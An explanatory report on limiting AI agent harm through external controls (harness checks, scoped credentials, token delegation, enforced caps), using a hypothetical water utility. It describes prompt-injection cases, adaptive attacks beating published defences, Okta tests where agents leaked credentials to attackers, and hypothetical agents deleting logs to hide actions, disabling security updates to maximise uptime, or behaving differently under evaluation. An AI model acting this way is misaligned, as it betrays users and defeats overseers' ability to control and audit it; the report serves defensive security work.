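# Limiting the harm of AI agents from outside the model: identity, data governance and action mapping

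## How an AI agent acts, and where its limits can be placed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can carry out a task over many steps. While a chatbot produces text for a person to read, an agent also produces requests to search a database, edit a file, answer a customer or pay an invoice, and other software carries them out. The person who sets the task usually states a goal and lets the agent choose the steps, so unlike with ordinary software, nobody has gone through those steps beforehand.

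Some of the steps an agent takes will be bad. One approach to security assumes this and tries to keep the harm small by using software, hardware or people outside the model to enforce limits. These external controls cover identity (whose authority the agent uses, and how much of it), data (what the agent may read and disclose) and effects (what its actions end up doing, to machines as well as databases).

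### One request, step by step

A hypothetical water utility uses an agent for maintenance. The agent can read work orders and contractors' emails, and reply to the contractors. It can also read a list of households with medical needs, such as home dialysis, which the utility uses to warn people before shutting off the water in their street. It can order parts, and it can propose pump settings, which a control-room operator accepts or rejects.

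A supervisor writes that a pump is vibrating, and asks the agent to arrange the repair and keep the pressure up in the meantime.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The prompt holds the utility's standing instructions, a description of every available tool and the supervisor's message.
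2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that other software perform an operation. A tool call is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here it asks for all work orders on that pump.
3. The harness, or a service to which the harness passes the call, runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
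5. The model produces the next call. Over several rounds it opens the contractor's latest email, looks up which households a shut-off would affect, orders a bearing and proposes a lower pump speed.
6. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Agents built on other models work in much the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

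Everything the agent does to the world therefore passes through step 3, where software can block it. The customer doesn't always run that software. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers, and the model may search, read and search again before the customer's harness receives anything. The customer therefore has nowhere to add a check on each search.

Step 4 matters just as much, because the supervisor's request, the work orders and the contractor's email all end up as text in one prompt. Labels in the prompt mark how much weight the model should give each part, but they work only if the model follows them.

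### Where a limit can sit

At least six places along this path can hold a limit.

| Place | What a limit there can do | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training and instructions | Make a bad request less likely | A standing instruction never to email household data |
| The harness | Compare a proposed tool call with the task before running it | Refuse a parts order that matches no open work order |
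| The runtime and network | Restrict files, programs and destinations | Block every connection except those to the supplier and the utility's own systems |
| The credential issuer | Give out short-lived access to one resource for one task | Issue purchasing access that expires when the work order closes |
| The system acted upon | Apply its own rules to every request | Reject any order above a set sum |
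| The physical device | Refuse an unsafe command, whoever sends it | Hold the pump below its rated speed |

The first five rows roughly follow OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams. The guide covers business systems but not machinery, so the last row adds what a utility needs. OpenAI also lists detection and response, which can shorten or help repair a harm, but only after the agent has acted.

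Training and instructions differ in kind from the other rows. An enforced limit stops an action regardless of the model's output, while an advisory check only warns or recommends. An instruction in the prompt is advisory because the action stops only if the model follows the instruction. A second model that reviews the first one's tool calls is also advisory, unless the harness automatically blocks the calls that the reviewer rejects. OpenAI sees a use for both kinds but says an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

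*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) provides some evidence for that rule. In its experiments, some models identified a claim in their context as forged and made the tool call anyway. A fully logged re-run contained 509 executions, and in 25 of them a single response contained both the doubt and the call. That is about one in twenty, which is a lot if the call moves money. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped once they had detected the forgery, so a utility that swaps one model for another could lose that restraint without noticing.

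OpenAI advises placing an enforced limit as close as possible to the effect. A spending cap inside the purchasing system blocks an order over the limit whether it comes from the agent, someone using a stolen password or a bug in the harness. But the purchasing system has very little information about why the part was ordered. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how a restriction can be lost even when every component works as designed. A user permits an agent to send one particular summary to one particular person. The credential issuer turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would let the agent send anything to anyone.

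The harness is an attractive place for limits because it has access to both the task and the call, but it does not isolate anything by itself. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, and the harness describes it to the model at the start of each conversation. The sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running shell commands. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services, run outside the sandbox and, Bolin writes, must enforce their own guardrails.

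### Mistake, manipulation and misalignment

An agent can do harm without an attacker. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoices depend on the subscription, the vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, so the agent renews it. In doing so, it enters into a contract on the company's behalf, which nobody asked it to do. This is a mistake about the scope of the task that a conscientious new employee might also make.

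An attacker usually manipulates an agent through prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a contractor's email to the water utility might contain, below the signature, a request to attach the medical-needs list to the reply. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence, classes this as indirect injection. If *I* is the user's request, *C* the material the agent retrieves and δ the attacker's text, an indirect injection leaves *I* unchanged and replaces *C* with *C* ⊕ δ, where ⊕ means joining the two texts. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the request becomes *I* ⊕ δ.

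A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people in charge of it want. This can happen without a hostile email, so filters that screen incoming text can do nothing about it. A misaligned model may also search for gaps in a limit, while a model that is only mistaken would hit one by chance.

Designers differ in how much of this they try to cover. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of an agent's sandbox, assumes an attacker who controls web pages, files and messages but cannot touch the model, the user's task or the monitor. It also excludes harm done by the agent's response text alone. That exclusion is reasonable for a coding agent but not for the water utility, where a pump proposal is text that an operator reads and acts on. A wrong but persuasive proposal does harm by convincing an operator who is authorized to change the setting.

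### What older computer security supplies

Most of the vocabulary for external controls is about fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Until then, security had largely meant keeping outsiders out. The Air Force now had to worry about a malicious user with legitimate access and the ability to run programs. An AI agent that has gone wrong is in much the same position as that user.

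The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each actor, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. In the water agent's row, the cell for the household list would hold "read", the cell for purchasing "create order", and the cell for the pump controller nothing at all. Anderson set three requirements:

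- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III, which several teams had already broken into. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which ran on the program's behalf with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor counts as part of the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

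By the same standard, a language model cannot be the reference monitor for its own actions, because anyone who can get text into its context can tamper with it, and nobody can test its behaviour completely. Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes something else has identified every user, secured the premises and protected the communication lines.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it calls for caution in reusing an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege means that every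 program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for this was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

Both principles are harder to apply to agents. Zhou and Zhang point out that "the job" no longer determines which privileges are needed, because an agent can often reach one goal by several plans. The water agent could estimate demand from pressure readings on the utility's own computers, or send household records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task can be done without any of them. Complete mediation is harder because one tool call can trigger further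 effects in other services, and a check on the call alone does not cover them.

A system can fail even when it performs every check. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the operators gave the compiler a licence to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had the licence, and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

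According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not specify which authority applied to a given write. He proposed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

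*Kairos* notes that an agent that follows an injected instruction is also a confused deputy, because it works for the attacker while staying within the authority it was given. The water agent is allowed to read the household list and to write to contractors, so sending the list to a contractor breaks no rule about either tool. Capabilities would help less here than they did with the compiler. The compiler has separate code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer can attach the right capability token to each, whereas a model chooses from all its tokens based on one prompt, part of which the attacker wrote.

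### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI uses three terms to compare deployments. An agent's reachable surface, or reach, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it can still do with all enforced limits in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. OpenAI, which sells agents, gives no scale for these measures and reports no tests of them, so they are suited to ranking deployments roughly and finding the weak spot in each.

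The water agent has a wide reach. Suppose the utility caps each parts order, requires the operator to accept each pump setting and keeps the pump below its rated speed. The blast radius still includes many small unwanted orders, because a cap on each order does not cap the total. It also includes a bad pump setting within the rated range if the operator accepts it. That acceptance is an independent decision only if the operator has information beyond the agent's explanation.

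The maximum completed effect is the disclosure of the medical-needs list, which is worse than either of these. The agent can read the list and send it to a contractor in a reply without anyone else's approval, and nobody can recall it once it has arrived. If the utility removed the agent's access to the list, the worst the agent could complete alone might be a surplus of bearings, but it could no longer find out whether a shut-off would cut the water to someone on dialysis.

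## The case for limits outside the model

The water utility could instruct its agent never to email the medical-needs list, and choose a model that usually obeys. It could also set up its mail system to block the list from being sent. People who favour external controls do not object to the instruction, but they would plan as though the model will one day ignore it.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, makes this case most directly. It summarises AWS's reply to NIST, the US standards agency, which asked industry in January 2026 how to secure agents. AWS argues that a language model cannot enforce security because it is probabilistic. The model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and software picks from the likely ones. The same prompt can therefore lead to an acceptable response on one request and a violation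 on the next, as AWS notes in *Agentic security*, a post about detecting and containing attacks. Always picking the most likely text would remove most of this variation, but it wouldn't help much. If an agent reads a slightly different email, its prompt still changes, and nobody can work out in advance which emails would lead to a bad tool call.

A clean test record is weak evidence that an agent will keep behaving safely once it is in use. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn that current security evaluations of agents only partly reproduce real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. They also warn that an agent may behave differently while it is being evaluated.

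Designers can limit the damage from a model's failures even when they cannot predict them. AWS calls its version of this a security box. Fixed rules outside the agent determine which tools it can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach, and every exchange between the agent and the world has to pass through them. This is more or less Anderson's reference monitor applied to an agent. AWS also thinks the box makes agents more useful. Agents are useful because they adapt their steps to new situations, and a designer who relies on instructions alone has to restrict some of that freedom.

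Limits have to be in place before an agent acts because agents act faster than people can respond. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, a September 2026 news report, covers guidance by AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The guidance proposes measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable, although agents act in milliseconds. It also advises collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents, before tuning the software that looks for abnormal behaviour. Those agents therefore run for a month before the detection works properly, whereas a rule that blocks a tool call works from the first day.

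### How model-side defences fared against adaptive attacks

Many developers have tried to make the model, or the filters around it, better at resisting manipulation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Some of the defences changed the prompt to emphasise the user's task. Others trained the model on known attacks, screened its inputs or outputs with a separate detector, or relied on a check that was supposedly hidden from the attacker.

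The attacks got past all 12 defences, and against most of them the success rate was above 90%. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed collection of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defence. One training method, for example, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

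The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A typical criminal may give up sooner, and newer models may resist better than those of 2025. The study is also one-sided as evidence for external controls, because all 12 defences are designed to influence the model or recognise bad text, and none enforces a limit on what the agent may do. The results therefore show that a utility shouldn't rely on such defences to protect the medical-needs list, but they don't show that a permission rule would have stopped the attacks.

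### One rule for several kinds of failure

The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to nearly everything on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which investigators would need after a break-in. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Among other measures, the agencies recommend denying agents write access to their logs. That rule would have stopped the insider. It would also stop an agent that mistakenly deletes logs to free disk space, or a misaligned agent that deletes them to hide what it has done. Whoever writes the rule doesn't need to guess which of these will happen. By contrast, a filter for prompt injection can only help against manipulation, and clearer instructions mostly help against mistakes.

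In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require reboots. The agent has done what its stated goal rewards, with no attacker involved. A rule that prevents the agent from changing update settings would still work.

The coverage is uneven, though, because an attacker or a misaligned agent may search for a gap in the rule. A rule also gives no protection if it permits the harmful action. The utility's agent has separate permissions to read the medical-needs list and to write to contractors, so it could send them the list, whatever the cause.

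An outside limit is also easier to inspect. An engineer can read a rule that refuses parts orders above $5,000, then place test orders above and below that amount to confirm that the purchasing system enforces it. The engineer does not need to understand the model, and the rule stays the same when the utility changes models. AWS says its engineers have gone beyond testing and formally verified, or mathematically proved, key parts of the software that isolates its agents from one another.

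A proof of that kind can show whether software follows its specification, but not whether $5,000 is the right sum for the utility. A mistake in a fixed rule also recurs every time the rule is applied. OpenAI says that no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe. It also points out that a connection that only reads data today may be able to change it after an update, so an engineer has to repeat the inspection when the tools change. The agencies add that many failures come from interactions between components, which checking each component separately can miss.

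### The arithmetic of a cap

A modest limit can be worth more than a large improvement in the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year, and 0.1% of them go wrong at a cost of $2 million each. The company can then expect ten bad tasks and a loss of $20 million a year.

The company can buy a model that errs a tenth as often, which leaves one bad task and an expected $2 million. Or it can keep the old model and cap each loss at $5,000, which leaves ten bad tasks and an expected $50,000. No cap is perfect, so let *q* be the share of bad tasks in which it fails and the full loss occurs. With *N* tasks, an error rate *p*, a capped loss *c* and an uncapped loss *L*, the expected annual loss is

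*N* × *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *L*].

If the cap fails in 1% of bad tasks, this comes to 10 × ($4,950 + $20,000), or about $250,000. The table also shows the chance that the company suffers at least one full $2 million loss during the year, assuming tasks go wrong independently.

| Case | Bad tasks a year | Expected loss a year | Chance of a $2 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | $20 million | Over 99% |
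| Model errs a tenth as often | 1 | $2 million | 63% |
| Cap that never fails | 10 | $50,000 | None |
| Cap that fails in 1% of bad tasks | 10 | About $250,000 | About 10% |
| Better model and the 1% cap | 1 | About $25,000 | About 1% |
| Cap that fails in 1% of eight mistakes and half of two deliberate attempts | 10 | About $2.2 million | 66% |

The cap beats the better model as long as the cap fails in fewer than about 10% of bad tasks. At a failure rate of 1%, about $200,000 of the $250,000 comes from the cases where the cap fails. Lowering the cap from $5,000 to zero would save less than $50,000, while halving its failure rate would save about $100,000. A company with these numbers should make the cap more reliable before lowering it.

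The last row of the table shows the main weakness in the argument. The cap's value depends on how often it fails when the agent has already gone wrong, and a company that tests the cap on ordinary tasks doesn't measure that. Suppose eight of the ten bad tasks are honest mistakes, in which the cap fails 1% of the time. In the other two, an attacker or a misaligned model looks for a gap and finds it 50% of the time. The expected loss is then slightly higher than with the better model and no cap. The 50% is invented, but agents have got around enforced limits in practice, so the company can't assume the true figure is tiny.

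The case for a cap therefore depends on whether it fails independently of the model. A spending limit inside the purchasing system is largely independent if the agent has no permission to change it. A second copy of the same model that approves each order is much less independent, because an email that misleads one copy may well mislead the other. A limit in a settings file that the agent can edit offers little protection, because an agent that has gone wrong can remove it.

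The error rate is also less stable than the calculation assumes. A rate of 0.1% in ordinary use is a poor guide to a week in which someone is sending the agent hostile emails. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a designer should expect a determined attacker to raise *p* greatly. This strengthens the case for a cap, provided the attacker can't also raise *q*.

Money is also unusually easy to cap. The utility can limit a bad parts order to $5,000, but it can't keep the harm small once a contractor has the whole medical-needs list. To prevent that harm, it has to withhold the list, reduce it to the few households that the job affects, or block the route by which the list would get out. The calculation leaves out the value of the useful work that such limits also stop.

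### Who holds the view, and how far they take it

AWS was one of many respondents to NIST's request. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. The organisations that have published guidance since then mostly agree that some limits belong outside the model, but they differ over how much the model should contribute and which tasks an agent should be given at all.

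The SANS and AWS guidance is the strictest about the model. It states that "The model is never the control," as quoted by Help Net Security. It calls for a policy engine, a program that applies written rules, to refuse every tool call that no rule allows. High-impact actions go to a person, however confident the system is. Low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high, so the guidance still relies partly on an automated judgement. In its own post, AWS says specialised AI agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, but it thinks a few boundaries will probably stay permanent because the consequences of crossing them are unacceptable. Until then, AWS would compare an agent's recommendations with people's decisions and the outcomes, and widen the agent's freedom one type of operation at a time.

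The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies are stricter about which tasks agents should do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. Until standards mature, the agencies would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". On that advice, the water utility's agent should not have the medical-needs list. Alongside these outside limits, the agencies recommend work on the model itself, including training it on simulated attacks, ranking the instructions it receives and filtering its inputs.

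OpenAI takes a middle position. Its guide requires limits to work even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, but it also relies on instructions to improve the agent's planning and get it to ask for help.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, makes the mildest case. It recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text in the prompt can override. It says these limits alone may not balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers, which are models trained to flag attacks. The brief focuses on attackers and says only that the same measures may also help with accidents. It also uses "misaligned" more broadly than most alignment researchers do, to include an agent misled by a hostile email or by its own accumulated errors.

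The guidance that the agencies, the Forum, OpenAI and AWS have set out includes no trial comparing losses with and without a security box. The argument for using one is based on the model's known unreliability, long experience with other software and arithmetic like that above.

### Who has to build the limits

If safety depends on more than the model, the model's developer cannot provide all of it. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among developers, deployers, users and outside parties. Developers should anticipate how customers will use a model, defend it against injection and help others build safeguards. Deployers, who put an agent into service, should isolate it, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep records for investigators. Users decide which tasks and permissions to give an agent, and the Forum notes that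 the possible damage grows with those permissions. Outside parties such as merchants and websites may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has.

In the water utility example, the model's developer can make it less likely to obey a hostile email. Only the utility knows that the medical-needs list is sensitive and that a pump has a rated speed, so it must set the limits that depend on those facts. The supervisor decides whether arranging a repair requires access to that list. The bearing supplier could refuse an order that the agent has no authority to place.

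The Forum's list gives the least detail on companies that supply tools and harnesses. It defines them but assigns them no specific duties. Yet in its brief, the Forum describes the harness as a natural place to enforce limits and warns that a compromised tool can run harmful code and feed instructions to the model. A utility that buys a ready-made connection to its purchasing system could reasonably assume that the seller has checked it, while the seller assumes that the utility will.

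The division of responsibility also depends on how a company buys its agent. According to OpenAI, a provider that runs the whole platform takes on much of the responsibility for isolation and infrastructure. The customer still decides who may start the agent, what data and applications it may use and when someone must approve an action. The utility would therefore still have to decide about the list if it moved to a hosted agent.

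Several of the organisations making this case would profit if it were accepted. AWS's post on the four principles recommends its own products for agent identity, tool access and policy enforcement. Gee Rittenhouse, who helped write the SANS and AWS guidance, oversees three of AWS's security products, and his post about the guidance promotes all three. Companies that sell models have a different interest, because the argument for limits on the customer's side also places more of the blame on the customer when an agent does harm. The government agencies have no such products to sell and recommend the tightest restrictions on use. Nasr's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have benefited if the model-side defences had worked. The utility can start acting on the argument by setting an order limit in its existing purchasing system, without buying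 a new identity or policy product.

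## Agent identity and delegated authority

An order limit in the purchasing system applies to everyone who places an order, but most other limits depend on who is making the request. If the water utility wants its agent to buy pump parts but not treatment chemicals, the purchasing system has to distinguish the agent from the engineers who use the same system.

The agent therefore needs to be a principal, which means that it can hold authority and the utility can attribute actions to it. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. An engineer who gives the agent a job delegates part of their own authority to it under stated conditions. The agent may then delegate part of that authority to another agent.

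### Why a borrowed login fails

The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it the engineer's username and password. The purchasing records then show that the engineer ordered a bearing, even if the agent did it. If the order is wrong, the utility can't tell which of them made the mistake, and an engineer who did place a bad order can blame the agent. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post for NIST, warns against carrying such habits over to agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report on the post, the problem is partly legal, because it has to be clear who acted in a financial transaction or on a medical record.

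A borrowed login also gives the agent too much access. The engineer's password may open the contractors' invoices and the pump controls, which the agent doesn't need to buy a bearing. The engineer might not touch those systems for weeks, but an agent can try all of them in minutes. @IT adds that an agent may find exposed credentials and use them to gain more access.

The utility could instead create a service account, a login for software, and let all its agents share it. The log then shows that some agent placed the order, but not which one or for whom. The account also needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so an agent that only needs to read work orders can also buy parts. And the utility can't cut off one agent without changing the password for all of them.

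In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that service accounts suit long-lived software such as a payroll system. Their keys often stay the same for a long time. An agent may finish its job in minutes, but copies of the key remain in memory and logs, where an attacker can find and reuse them. NIST notes that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades.

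### From the engineer's request to the order

Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to replace a worn bearing in pump 7. The maintenance agent passes the purchase to a purchasing sub-agent, which has its own prompt and tools. The utility also runs an identity broker, a service that issues credentials. OpenAI and Silverlock describe broadly the same sequence:

1. The broker identifies the running software. The server that hosts the agent vouches for the program, and the program receives a short-lived certificate. This is its workload identity. SPIFFE, an open standard, defines a common form of it. Two agents built on the same model have different workload identities.
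2. The broker binds the task to the engineer, who has signed in the usual way. It creates a task token, which is a signed record of who asked for the work, which agent will do it and what the work is.
3. The agent's harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action, such as reading the work orders for pump 7.
4. When the maintenance agent hands over the purchase, the broker issues a new and narrower credential to the sub-agent.
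5. The purchasing system checks that credential against the actual order.
6. Each component logs its part, so an investigator can follow the chain from the bearing back to the engineer.
7. The credentials expire when the work is done, or the broker revokes them earlier if something goes wrong.

In Silverlock's design, somebody writes a template in advance for each kind of task. Let *T* be the permissions in the pump-repair template, *E* the engineer's permissions and *A* the agent's. The most the task can do is

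*T* ∩ *E* ∩ *A*,

less anything that the owners of the systems forbid. A junior engineer who may not order parts therefore can't get round this by asking the agent to order them. A senior engineer who may buy treatment chemicals doesn't pass that permission on, because the template for a pump repair leaves it out. The agent cannot widen its authority along the way. If the job turns out to need more, someone has to authorise a new task.

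OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard published in 2020, provides a format for steps 3 and 4. OAuth is the system that lets a person give one application limited access to another. An exchanged token has a field for the current actor, and earlier actors can be nested inside it. How much narrower each new token is depends on the broker's policy. In this example the two main tokens might contain the following:

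| Contents | Maintenance agent's task token | Purchasing sub-agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The engineer | The engineer |
| Current actor | Maintenance agent | Purchasing sub-agent |
| Earlier actors | None | Maintenance agent |
| Task | Replace the bearing in pump 7 | Replace the bearing in pump 7 |
| Where it works | At the broker, in exchange for narrower credentials | At the purchasing system |
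| Permitted actions | Read pump 7's work orders; order parts up to $5,000 | Order one bearing of a stated model, up to $400, for delivery to the depot |
| Lifetime | Four hours | Ten minutes |
| Key needed to use it | The maintenance agent's | The sub-agent's |

Every hand-over has its own check:

| Hand-over | Who checks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to maintenance agent | Broker | The engineer has signed in and may order parts. The agent's certificate is valid. The request fits the pump-repair template. |
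| Maintenance agent to sub-agent | Broker | The maintenance agent holds the key that goes with its token. The new permissions and lifetime fit inside the old ones. The sub-agent's certificate is valid. |
| Sub-agent to purchasing system | Purchasing system | The signature is genuine, and the credential is current and meant for this system. The sub-agent holds the right key. The order is for one bearing of that model, within $400, to the depot. |

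Suppose a supplier's web page contains hidden instructions for the sub-agent to order ten pumps for delivery to another address. The purchasing system refuses the order without having to detect the injection. If the sub-agent tries to open the medical-needs list, its credential doesn't work. But these checks don't limit the maintenance agent's own access to the list and to the contractors' email.

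The last row of the first table describes a protection against token theft. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it. A standard called DPoP makes the sender sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The signature covers the web address and the type of request but not the body, where the number of bearings would usually be. Silverlock's solution is for the harness to freeze the complete request, have it checked, and send exactly that version.

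OpenAI wants the log to connect the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and its effect. Silverlock would build the log from records made by the broker, the harness and the network, because an attacker who can influence what an agent does can also influence how the agent reports it. His log also separates reading from changing, since reading ten thousand records poses a different problem from altering them. It still has gaps where traffic bypasses the checkpoints or is encrypted. Both sources advise against storing everything the agent reads and writes, because that would make the log itself a privacy risk.

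### Tokens whose scope can only shrink

The second hand-over works only if the sub-agent can't change $400 to $4,000 in its credential. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, prevent this with a chain of short codes. A function called HMAC computes each code from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but it isn't feasible to work out the key from the code.

The issuer keeps a secret key *K*. It gives the token an identifier *n* and computes a first code, *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*). Each restriction *r* then produces a new code, with the previous code serving as the key:

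*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁), *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂).

The token carries the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest code. Suppose *r*₁ is "parts for pump 7" and the maintenance agent holds *s*₁. The agent can add *r*₂, "one bearing, up to $400", by computing *s*₂, which it passes to the sub-agent. To remove the price limit, the sub-agent would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. The purchasing system has *K*, so it can recompute the chain from the beginning, and it rejects the token if the result doesn't match the token's code.

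The holder of a macaroon can narrow the authority it grants without contacting the issuer, which is convenient when an agent starts dozens of sub-agents. It also means the issuer may not know that a hand-over took place. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) instead routes every hand-over through a broker. The broker signs each new token and ties it to the program that will use it, and only that program may pass the authority on. The broker therefore has to be running whenever one agent delegates to another.

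Neither method helps if the first token was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose permissions by comparing each permission's meaning with the task, and these systems may use a language model to do so. If the model picks "order any part" for a bearing job, the chain of codes protects that permission as well as it would the right one. The issuer can also lose a correct restriction when turning a policy into a credential, as in the earlier mail example.

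### Credentials that the agent never sees

An agent that cannot edit its credential might still be persuaded to give it away. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests by Okta, a company that sells identity management, on agents built with the open-source platform OpenClaw.

In one test, the researchers asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. Although nobody had asked for credentials, the agent put its whole store of them into the email field, including passwords and a GitHub token. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so this is close to a worst case.

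Another test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. The researchers played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to instruct the agent. They asked the agent to fetch an access token but not to show it in the chat, since that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed the token in a window on the owner's computer. The researchers then reset the agent, so it no longer remembered this, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot, which showed the token, in the Telegram chat.

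In a third test, an agent handed over a long-lived token for a Gmail account and immediately warned the user to revoke it. Kirk and Daly give no success rates and also describe Claude-based agents that refused. The tests show that such leaks can happen but provide little evidence of how often they do.

Kirk and Daly conclude that "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." Instead, another program holds the password. The agent requests an operation, and the program checks the request, logs in, does the work and returns only the result. Zhou and Zhang describe a version called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation and the program carries out only that operation. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the private key and the model never receives it.

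The arrangement protects the credential better than it protects the utility. A hostile email can still persuade the agent to request a harmful operation, and a custodian that performs whatever the agent requests is nearly as dangerous as a leaked password while the attack lasts. The custodian also has to be out of the agent's reach. OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can open, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine as its harness might find the harness's key. A custodian that holds the passwords for every system is also an attractive target.

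### How much of this agent software provides

Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common software for building agents includes these protections. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, they require that the agent can't exceed the authority somebody delegated to it, that another program can't use a stolen credential, and that the log shows on whose authority each action took place.

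They derive eight requirements from this and compare them with three toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The results apply to default settings.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace all authority back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Let each hand-over only narrow authority | No | No |
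| Tie each credential to one running program | No | Partly |
| Keep credentials short-lived | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make a revocation reach every checkpoint promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete log in which tampering shows | No | No |
| Make the decision outside the model | No | Partly |

The last requirement matters most, because if permissions depend on the model, an attacker who controls the model also controls the permissions. The MCP column is less reliable than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP no credit for replacing keys or for revocation, and partial credit for its log.

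They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, but only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification of MCP. A "no" means that a developer has to add the protection, and none of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system. A "no" is still a useful warning for a utility whose contractor has built an agent with one of these toolkits and changed nothing.

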